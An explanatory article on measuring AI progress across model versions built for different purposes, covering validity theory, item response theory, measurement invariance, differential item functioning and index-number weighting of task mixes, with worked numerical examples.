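# Comparing AI capabilities across versions built for different tasks

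## What it means to say a new version is more capable

AI companies release new versions of their systems every few months. People usually show how much each version improves on the last by plotting test scores against release dates and drawing a line through the points. Investors, officials and forecasters read these charts as a record of progress, but developers often design successive versions for different work, which makes it unclear what the line measures.

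Suppose a developer releases a chat model for answering questions and drafting text, and eighteen months later releases a successor trained to work alone on a software project for hours at a time. Each is "the latest version" on its release day. Someone tests both on the same programming problems, gets 40% and 70%, and draws a trend line between the scores. The 30-point rise may reflect greater skill at those problems, at software work in general, or something like overall ability. Part of it may also come from the software around the second model, which let it run and correct its own code, while the first could only type an answer.

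Published comparisons have the same difficulty. In November 2026 the developer Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.2 as a model for technical problems that take days, and advised customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. The score table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compares the two models on fourteen tests. Fable 5.2 leads on nearly all, though in three rows the score belongs to a different model, Claude Mythos 5.2. On one test of office work, Fable 5.2 leads by 66.1% to 61.2% when scored with a rubric (a list of grading criteria) but trails by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo scale, the kind of rating used in chess.

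### The vocabulary of a comparison

A system is a model together with the prompts, tools, budgets and safeguards it runs with. The difference between a system and its model matters in practice. For example, a customer who asks Fable 5.2 about biology may get an answer from an Opus model, because Anthropic's safeguards reroute many such queries. A version is one released or tested state of a system, with a name and a date, and its intended tasks are the work the developer optimised it for. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an item is a single question or task in it. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step as an agent.

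The protocol is everything the tester fixes about how a test runs: the prompt, scaffold, budget, number of attempts and grader. It also includes the choice of items, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

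A score is distinct from the construct, which is the ability the tester wants to measure. "Mathematical reasoning", for example, is a construct that nobody observes directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, a systematised concept that spells out what counts, the instrument, and the individual measurements. They say that people in machine learning tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument. This is especially harmful when versions differ in purpose. "Coding" can mean writing a short function on request or repairing a large program over a day, and an axis labelled "coding" hides which one the tester meant.

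### Validity belongs to the reading of a score

Whether the line on a chart means progress is a question of validity, a term from educational and psychological testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, because a score also depends on who answers and in what context. He therefore rejected the everyday practice of calling a test valid or invalid.

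Messick named two ways an interpretation of a test score can fail, and both occur in comparisons of AI versions. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test is too narrow for the ability in question, as when short programming puzzles are used to measure ability at long coding jobs. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the ability affects the score. An older model may give the right answer but lose the mark because its reply is in the wrong format. A newer model's training data may have included the test items, which AI researchers call contamination.

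Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned this view into a method. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) separates the interpretive argument, which is the series of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion, from the validity argument, which is the case for believing those inferences and assumptions. Which evidence is worth collecting therefore depends on the conclusion. Without this guide, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, whether or not it bears on the conclusion. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) adds that ambitious claims are more useful than modest ones but need more support.

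He also held that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, so good evidence at one point cannot make up for a gap at another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cautions that this rule presupposes that the links form a chain, whereas in AI separate groups commonly produce the pieces and somebody assembles them into an argument afterwards. One example is a chart whose first dot comes from a developer's announcement and whose second comes from an independent laboratory.

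Some theorists reject this usage and hold that validity belongs to the test itself, which is valid if the ability it is meant to measure causes the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's method to machine learning and treats the two accounts as compatible, with the causal account describing what measurement is and Kane's describing how to justify a conclusion from it. Kane's account is more useful for comparing versions, because a benchmark can be good enough to rank two systems without reliably showing how far apart they are.

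### Four claims that one line can carry

A reader may take the line connecting two versions on a chart to mean that the newer one is better at a named task, better at the work it was built for, or more capable in general. The reader may also take it to show the rate at which capability is improving.

Even the claim about a named task comes in two forms. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ reliably on the first measure but not the second, because estimates of generalized accuracy must account for chance in which questions were included. Suppose two versions score 70% and 75% on 200 items. Each score has a standard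 error of about 3 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. If the errors were independent, the 5-point gap would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance could easily produce it. Since both versions answer the same items, an item-by-item comparison can often estimate the gap more precisely. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for generalizing from the items to the population: the test data are independent of the model (contamination violates this), the items are random draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

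To show that a version is better at the work it was built for, a tester needs items that represent that work in roughly the right proportions, under conditions close to real use. The Remote Labor Index, which sets AI agents real freelance projects, comes nearer to this than most tests, and Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on it against 21.3% for Opus 5.5. That is good evidence about freelance projects, but it is evidence about days-long engineering only so far as the two kinds of work are alike. If a chat model's successor is built for long coding tasks, a long coding test can show that the successor is better at those tasks, but not whether it got worse at conversation. No single test covers the claim that each version does its own job better than its predecessor did a different job, and scores on two separate tests have no common unit.

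Calling a new version "more capable in general" requires scores on many unlike tasks and some reason to think one ability lies behind them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among capability benchmarks, two tests with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as two tests with the same label. This could support the idea of a broad common ability, or it could mean that the tests do not separate different abilities, in which case adding more tests adds less breadth than it seems to. The study's design limits the support for either reading. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and over so wide a range the large ones may well win at nearly everything. Two neighbouring versions built for different purposes are harder to compare. The study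 also excluded every task that takes more than one exchange, so the correlations do not cover long coding jobs.

A rate is the most demanding of these claims in one respect: it requires distances between versions, while the others can often rely on order alone. Distances are less reliable than order. The best-studied example is in image recognition, where the best error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues later rebuilt the test set by the original recipe. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Tests on other image collections also showed large drops and a stable order. ImageNet therefore supports the claim that image classifiers improved, but gives much weaker support to any figure for how fast. A rate also requires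 more than two versions, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

### What goes into a score

Fabricio Costa, who audited the public record on 62 AI systems, wrote down everything that can move a dot on such a chart. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, starts from the point that a score is an observation and not an intrinsic property of a model. In compact form:

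Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score that one model gets on one version of one benchmark on one date. The Greek letter θ (theta) is the model's underlying ability, which nobody observes. It may have several dimensions, such as one for conversation and one for long coding jobs. It is also specific to a date, because the model behind a name can change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model in compressed form or with a shorter context. The function h turns ability into a score and is specific to one version of one benchmark, so it changes when the benchmark is replaced or revised. For instance, when the evaluator METR revised its test of long tasks, Costa found that the new results were not simply the old ones plus a constant on a logarithmic scale.

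Here p is the prompting or agent protocol, r is the resources the model may use to answer, and j is the judge or scoring procedure. In its wider sense, "protocol" covers all three. The term ε is random error.

Anthropic's table contains differences in nearly every term. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, each laboratory's scores come from its own tasks, so h differs between columns. The cybersecurity and protein-design scores for Opus 5.5 come from runs without safeguards, while its other scores come from runs with them, so p differs. On one coding test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort, so r differs. The reversal between rubric and Elo on the office-work test reflects a difference in j.

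Now subtract the older version's score from the newer one's:

Y₂ − Y₁ = h₂(θ₂; p₂, r₂, j₂) − h₁(θ₁; p₁, r₁, j₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)

If the benchmark, protocol, resources and judge are the same for both versions, only ability and noise separate the two scores. If any of them differs, its effect is also part of the gap, and an analyst cannot tell from the gap alone how much it contributed. If θ has several dimensions, a version can also rise on one and fall on another, and "more capable" then has no meaning until somebody specifies how much each dimension counts. Costa uses the equation as an accounting identity that lists what an analyst must hold fixed or correct for, and does not fit it to data. The following sections cover its terms one at a time.

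### From ability to score: the logistic curve

Even with everything else fixed, equal steps in ability need not produce equal steps in score. The standard model of this relation comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tests. For a single item,

probability of success = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability again, b is the difficulty of the item (no longer a label for the benchmark), and a is the slope, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty the probability is exactly 50%. Set a to 1 and b to 0, and let four successive versions have abilities 0, 1, 2 and 3:

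| Ability θ | Probability of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 20.1 | 3 |

Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7. Plotting the scores therefore makes steady progress look like it is slowing.

The last two columns show how to correct for this. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under the logistic curve, the log-odds equal a(θ − b), so they increase linearly with ability. On this scale, moving from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41 and moving from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, so the second move is a larger gain in ability even though it covers fewer percentage points.

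How well an item distinguishes two versions depends on its difficulty. Versions with abilities 1 and 2 succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time on an item of difficulty −3, so telling them apart would take thousands of attempts. A benchmark made of such items is saturated for these versions, meaning its scores no longer separate them. On an item of difficulty 1, the same versions succeed 50% and 73% of the time.

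The curve assumes that a single ability lies behind each item. Desai and colleagues, who use a version in which all items share one slope, caution that this assumption probably fails for some of their benchmarks. The curve's scale is also partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a move from 2 to 4 becomes a move from 12 to 14, and "twice as capable" means nothing. Differences between abilities stay the same, but their unit is also a convention. Anyone who builds a common scale from many tests, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index, has to choose both the zero and the unit.

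## Models built for different tasks, and whether a test measures the same thing in each

The logistic curve gives each version one ability and each item one difficulty, so an analyst who uses it to compare two versions assumes that every item is equally difficult for both. That is reasonable when a developer built both versions in much the same way for similar work. But if the newer one learned mainly from software projects, coding items may have become easier for it while history questions stayed just as hard, in which case a single ability score misdescribes the change.

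### Developers change what they build for

Some developers announce changes in the tasks they optimize their models for. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of the model, states that the company had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and had turned towards tasks closer to how businesses use language models. The same announcement introduced Claude Code, a command-line tool to which programmers can delegate coding tasks, and reported a record score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

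This did not make the model worse at mathematics. Anthropic reported that the model did notably better in mathematics and science in a mode where it reasons at length before answering. The version may well have improved at everything, but more at some tasks than others. Charts of competition mathematics and software repair would then show different amounts of progress for the same release.

Other companies sell models for a single kind of work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names OpenAI's Codex series and Cursor's Tab as prominent specialised models, but says most current models are at least meant to do everything. A developer's stated aims are only weak evidence of a model's abilities, so whether a model is really specialised has to be judged from its scores.

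### Traces of specialisation in the scores

If models differed only in overall ability, one number per model would predict all its scores, apart from noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted one number per model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explains 81% of the variation on average.

Some of the prediction errors vary by developer, though. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and less for tasks with images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. Differences in protocol could also explain part of the pattern,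 because many scores come from outside sources that did not give every model the same scaffold.

Epoch AI looked for the same thing with principal component analysis, which combines the benchmarks into a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size, as a general ability would produce.

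The next component had positive weights on tests in which a model carries out a job step by step, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld. It had negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI compared the component's size with that of components from random data and found it only borderline significant, so the pattern could partly be noise. The pattern fits the misses that Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, but the two results are not independent because both use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

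Two of the five models that score highest on this dimension are the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before Anthropic said it had shifted its focus. The tilt towards step-by-step work therefore looks like a lasting trait of one company's models rather than something new in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This affects any chart of the frontier, because the top score often passes from one company to another. A line from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, for example, runs from one end of the dimension to the other. That change of developer would account for some of the rise on a test of step-by-step computer work and would hide some of the progress on a hard mathematics test.

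### One ability, or many that rise together

It is still unclear why a single dimension captures so much. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world and suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

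When comparing models over time, a gain on a coding test is a fair sign of gains elsewhere if different abilities are deeply linked, but if the link depends on developers' choices, the gain is a sign only of what the developer worked on.

Correlations between benchmarks do not establish whether a test measures the same thing in models built for different tasks either. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. It also cautions that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

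Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. After he subtracted a straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark, it still explained 77%. So the common dimension partly reflects later models being better at everything, but most of it remains among models of the same age.

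Krakauer also asked whether the common dimension weakens as models specialise. He analysed three periods separately, using four older benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He reads this as evidence of growing specialisation, but warns that the samples are too small to confirm it.

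The last figure is especially unreliable. Four models can produce at most three components, so noise alone would put at least a third of the variation in the first component. By then, the models were also scoring near the maximum on the benchmarks, where small chance differences determine the ranking.

Another of Krakauer's results is weak evidence of specialisation. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but removing the component would produce nearly that average by arithmetic alone. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores must sum to about zero. Five quantities with equal spread that always sum to zero have an average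 correlation of exactly −0.25.

The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programs (0.53). This suggests two groups of skills, at least among these 19 models.

### Six versions of one model family

These analyses mix many companies' models. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, followed one family instead. They wrote a test of nine subtests and 428 items, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, modelled on a standard intelligence test for adults, and gave it to six versions of Google's Gemini. Some of the results, as percentages of items answered correctly:

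| Subtest | Items | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Algebraic puzzles in words | 39 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Algebraic puzzles in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Spotting what is missing from an image | 49 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

The two sets of algebraic puzzles, one in words and one in pictures, use the same mathematics. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the skill developed much faster in words than in pictures. That is true up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 38 of 39 on both. Over the whole series, the picture version gained more in log-odds (4.4 units against 3.8) because it started lower. Only the missing-detail subtest lagged throughout, gaining 1.2 units.

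OpenAI's models showed a similarly uneven pattern on the visual subtests, but two of the six, o1-mini and o3-mini, cannot accept images, so they have no visual scores to compare on any scale.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues summarised the Gemini series with a regression that gives each item its own difficulty and each version a single effect across all items. By this estimate, the odds of a right answer are 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The raw odds rose by a factor of 3.5 on the missing-detail subtest and about 86 on the picture puzzles. The second figure is imprecise because it depends on a single wrong answer, but 52 describes neither subtest well.

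### Measurement invariance

Specialists in psychological testing have a name for what that regression takes for granted. A test has measurement invariance if its items work the same way for every group of test takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against using human tests on AI, give the formal definition, which comes from Meredith (1993). With θ for ability, as before:

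F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

Here X is the test score, g is the test taker's group, and F is the probability distribution of the score. The equation must hold for every score, ability and group, so once the ability is known, the group gives no further information about the score. For two versions on the logistic curve, this means every item has the same difficulty b and the same slope a for both.

Weaker forms of the condition exist. Suppose the score on an item is a straight-line function of ability:

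X = α + λθ + ε

The loading λ is the number of points that one unit of ability adds, α is the average score at zero ability, and ε is noise. Metric invariance requires only that the loadings match across groups. That is not enough to compare versions, as subtracting one version's score from the other's shows:

X₂ − X₁ = (α₂ − α₁) + λ(θ₂ − θ₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)

If λ is 10 points per unit of ability and α is 5 points higher for the newer version, the newer version scores 5 points higher on average than an older version of equal ability. A reader would mistake this for half a unit of progress. Comparing versions therefore requires strong invariance, in which both λ and α match.

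Sühr and colleagues argue that we can't assume invariance even between two language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. With those counts, a gain of 10 points on law moves the average as much as a gain of 58 points on chemistry. Training a model further on law will raise its average, but it would be absurd to call that a rise in general intelligence. They accept such a benchmark as a way to rank models, but object to reading the ranking as a measurement of some underlying trait.

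### Finding the items that shift

An item shows differential item functioning when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To look for it between two versions, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose anchors, which here are items that the analyst has reason to think work alike for both versions.
2. Estimate each version's ability from the anchors alone.
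3. For every other item, use the logistic curve to predict how often a version of that ability should succeed.
4. Compare the prediction with the observed success rate in log-odds, and check that the gap is larger than chance would produce, with a correction for the number of items tested.

Suppose a test has 50 coding items and 50 items about everyday conversation, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1. An older, general version solves half of each kind. A newer version, built for coding, solves 73% of the coding items and 27% of the conversation items. Both solve 50 of the 100 items, so both have an overall ability of 0, and the curve predicts that each has a 50% chance of solving any item.

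A success rate of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1 and the predicted 50% to log-odds of 0, so the coding items have shifted by one log-odds unit in favour of the newer version. The conversation items have shifted by one unit against it. Neither shift is visible in the totals.

The size of these shifts depends on which items are used as anchors. The calculation above in effect anchored on the whole test. If the analyst anchors on the conversation items, the newer version's ability is estimated at −1, the curve predicts 27% on coding, and the coding items appear two units easier for that version. If the analyst anchors on the coding items, the ability estimate is +1 and the conversation items appear two units harder. All three descriptions fit the data equally well.

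The data determine only the relative change, a two-unit improvement in coding compared with conversation. An overall judgment also requires a weight for each kind of item, and no test for shifting items can provide those weights.

### A real gain or a faulty item

A shift does not show that the item is faulty. The newer version may have learned to code, its training data may have contained the answer, or the wording may be ambiguous in a way that misleads only one of the models. The statistic looks the same in each case, but the right response differs. Testers should drop or repair a faulty item but keep one that reflects a real gain, because dropping it would hide progress in the work the developer built the version to do.

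Educational testers also face this difficulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items written for US state assessments in English and mathematics. They trained language models to predict from an item's text how much it would shift between groups of pupils, then identified the words behind the predictions. Many of those words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. The items shifted because the groups differed in a sub-skill, and Maeda and Lu suggest this may be why human reviewers of flagged items so often reach confusing or inconclusive results.

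With AI systems, a tester can often find the cause by experiment. The most direct experiment is to test both versions on new items that measure the same skill and were written after both finished training. If the newer version keeps its one-unit advantage, the gain is real. If the advantage disappears, the newer version had probably seen the old items or something close to them. A shift shared by nearly all the coding items suggests a difference in skill, while large shifts in a few unrelated items suggest leaks or defects. If an advantage disappears when the tester asks for the answer in a different format, it has more to do with the format than with the ability.

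### Models with several abilities

Once a shift turns out to be a real gain in one skill, the natural remedy is to give each version more than one ability. With two:

probability of success = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ might be coding ability and θ₂ conversational ability. The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much the item draws on each, and d sets how hard it is. In the example, the older version has abilities (0, 0) and the newer one (1, −1). A coding item has weights (1, 0), a conversation item has (0, 1), and d is 0 for all items. The formula then gives the newer version the observed 73% on coding items and 27% on conversation items, with the same item parameters for both versions. Invariance appeared to fail under the one-ability model because the versions differ in two abilities.

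Several research groups have found profiles of this kind. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, and found that models with similar rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, can have quite different strengths. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated the skills of 3,811 models from their answers to 9,523 items. Its estimates can be used to compare a base model with a version further trained to follow instructions. That is close to the comparison needed here, since both versions come from the same model but have different purposes.

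In models with several abilities, different sets of abilities can fit the same answers equally well, a problem *SkillEval* describes as poor interpretability and non-identifiability. For example, replacing the two abilities above with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and doing the same to every item's weights leaves a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ unchanged, so every predicted score also stays the same. The data therefore fit "coding and conversation" and "overall level and tilt towards coding" equally well. An analyst has to choose between them on other grounds, and the labels that *From Benchmarks to Skills* attaches to its dimensions also depend on interpretation.

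Sparse data make this worse. Analysts who extended Epoch's index to four axes in 2026 (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests) had scores for only about 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark. Repeated runs gave different axes until the analysts added two assumptions, one about the ranking of human groups and one that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is mild and the data can override it, but where a new version has few scores, part of its measured progress comes from the assumption.

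### A version is a single test taker

In education, invariance tests compare large groups, such as pupils who speak different languages at home. A version of an AI system is a single test taker and has no obvious group to represent. An analyst can work around this in two ways, neither fully satisfactory.

One approach is to pool models into groups, for example by release date, but each group needs a lot of them. If n models in each group attempt an item and half of them succeed, the difference in difficulty between the groups has a standard error of about √(8/n), even if every model's ability is known exactly. With 27 models in each group, the standard error is 0.54, so a shift of a whole log-odds unit would be less than two standard errors. For that shift to equal three standard errors, a sensible margin when testing hundreds of items, each group needs 72 models. For a shift of half a unit,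 each group needs 288. Models are also not independent. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few originals.

Alternatively, the analyst can run each version many times on each item. If the older version succeeds on 50 of 100 attempts and the newer one on 73, the shift of one logit has a standard error of about 0.3, so the analyst can detect it. But each version's 100 attempts come from one system with one ability, and they differ only because text generation is random. They therefore cannot show how success on the item rises with ability, and the loadings stay unknown. Sühr and colleagues list whether a model counts as an individual or a population among the field's open problems.

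### What researchers have tested

Measurement invariance fails most clearly between people and models. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its loadings, which show how strongly each item reflects a trait, with those from 470 people. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each one every time. They concede that treating repeated runs as a population is disputable, and because the study concerns personality, it bears only indirectly on tests of capability.

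Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether items keep their difficulty when translated. They ran about 100 models on school arithmetic problems in 11 languages and on general-knowledge questions in 7. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the remaining arithmetic items and 31.8% of the remaining knowledge items shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 log-odds units, both larger than the shift in the coding example.

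Unlike a comparison of versions, this study kept the models the same and changed the test. It also covered only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Still, it shows that a benchmark's overall results can look stable while many of its items behave differently. Dhar and colleagues ranked the models on only the half of the arithmetic items that were most informative in one language, and that ranking correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking on the full test in another language.

 

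A related question is whether benchmarks measure distinct abilities. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. Besides comparing rankings, Desai and colleagues compared individual items across the benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether assuming two separate abilities predicted held-out answers better than assuming one shared ability. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a fitted model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

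Estimating separate abilities for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark raised AUC by 0.011 on average. Doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks raised it by 0.016, so separating knowledge from reasoning helped no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The rise was 0.062 for benchmarks of refusing harmful requests paired with benchmarks of not refusing harmless ones, so the method can find separate abilities where they exist.

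Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Replacing a multiple-choice test with one that a language model grades may therefore change the versions' ranking for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and the findings held in both groups. This is reassuring about the relations between benchmarks, but it does not test invariance across generations. If every coding item had become one unit easier for the later models, relative to everything else, the rankings and correlations within each group would not change. Krakauer's finding that the weights on four benchmarks barely moved as he added newer models has the same limitation, and he also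 added only one model at a time to an otherwise unchanged set.

Direct tests of whether items keep their difficulty from one generation of models to the next seem rare. The AIQ study has the right kind of data, with the same 428 items given to six versions in order of release, but its regression assumes a constant version effect across items. Letting that effect differ between subtests would show whether the subtests shifted in difficulty relative to one another, and the table above suggests they did. To find out which individual items shifted, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues would need to run each version on each item many times.

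## Weighting the tasks when the mix changes

An overall score offsets losses on some kinds of task with gains on others, so it depends on how much weight each kind gets. When developers change what their versions are for, the sensible weights change too, and the choice of weights can determine whether the newer version looks better or worse.

Suppose a company's older version is a chat assistant. Its customers devote 60% of their use to question answering, 30% to mathematics and 10% to coding. The newer version is a coding agent, and its customers devote 10%, 20% and 70% to the same tasks. The company tests both versions on all three:

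| | Older version | Newer version | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 80 | 74 | 60% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 60 | 54 | 30% | 20% |
| Coding | 20 | 60 | 10% | 70% |
| Total under the old mix | 68 | 66.6 | | |
| Total under the new mix | 34 | 60.2 | | |

Under the old mix, the older version's total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 68, and the newer version's is 44.4 + 16.2 + 6 = 66.6. Under the new mix, the older version's total is 8 + 12 + 14 = 34, and the newer version's is 7.4 + 10.8 + 42 = 60.2. With the same six task scores, the newer version is therefore 1.4 points behind under the old mix and 26.2 points ahead under the new one.

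In this example, the newer version loses 6 points on both question answering and mathematics and gains 40 on coding. If coding has weight c, the total changes by 40c − 6(1 − c) points, which is positive when c is above about 13%. Customers who do less coding than that were better off with the older version, however they divide the rest of their time. If the newer version had been better at all three tasks, the weights would have affected only the size of the gain.

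Judging each version at its own job changes both the version and the work, so the 11% fall from 68 for the older version to 60.2 for the newer one combines two effects. Moving the older version to the new work lowers its total from 68 to 34, and replacing it with the newer version then raises the total to 60.2. The drop to 34 comes only from the older version's low score on the coding test.

### The economists' index numbers

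Economists know this problem from price statistics. A household's shopping changes from year to year while prices change as well, so a statistician has to choose which year's basket to price. The standard formulas carry over if scores take the place of prices and shares of use take the place of quantities. Write s for a score and w for a weight, with 0 for the older version and its mix and 1 for the newer, and let Σ add up the tasks:

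Laspeyres index = Σw₀s₁ / Σw₀s₀ = 66.6 / 68 ≈ 0.98

Paasche index = Σw₁s₁ / Σw₁s₀ = 60.2 / 34 ≈ 1.77

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) ≈ 1.32

The Laspeyres index weights tasks by how people used the model before the release. That suits a customer whose work has not changed, but it misses the benefit to people who start handing over coding jobs because the model can now do them. The Paasche index applies the new mix to both versions, so it lowers the older version's score for failing at tasks that few people gave it. The Laspeyres index comes out lower than the Paasche here because users move towards the tasks on which scores rise. With consumer prices it usually comes out higher, because shoppers move away from goods whose prices rise.

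The Fisher index treats the two mixes alike, and swapping the versions gives exactly one divided by the original index. The Laspeyres index doesn't have this property, because its original value is 0.98 and swapping the versions would have to give 1.02, but computing it with the newer mix as the base gives 34 / 60.2 ≈ 0.56. The 32% gain on the Fisher index is still a compromise between the results for the two mixes, so a customer who knows their own mix should weight the tasks by that mix instead.

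All three formulas also rely on a common currency, which prices have and scores lack. Suppose the company swaps its coding test for an easier one of the same kind. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, making every item easier by 1.79 log-odds units turns the coding scores of 20 and 60 into 60 and 90. The versions and the difference in their coding ability haven't changed, but the Paasche index falls from 1.77 to 1.31 and the Fisher index from 1.32 to 1.13. So a weight in a composite both reflects how much a task matters and sets an exchange rate between points on different tests.

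### Chaining through the versions in between

When there are releases between the two versions, an analyst can compute an index for each step, update the weights every time and multiply the results. Suppose the company had also released a middle version that scored 78, 58 and 40, at a time when the mix was 35/25/40:

| Index | Direct | Chained through the middle version |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 0.98 | 1.10 |
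| Paasche | 1.77 | 1.44 |
| Fisher | 1.32 | 1.26 |

Chaining narrows the range because the task mix changes less at each step. It assumes that the mix at each step reflects the tasks people were doing at the time, and that somebody tested neighbouring versions on the same tasks.

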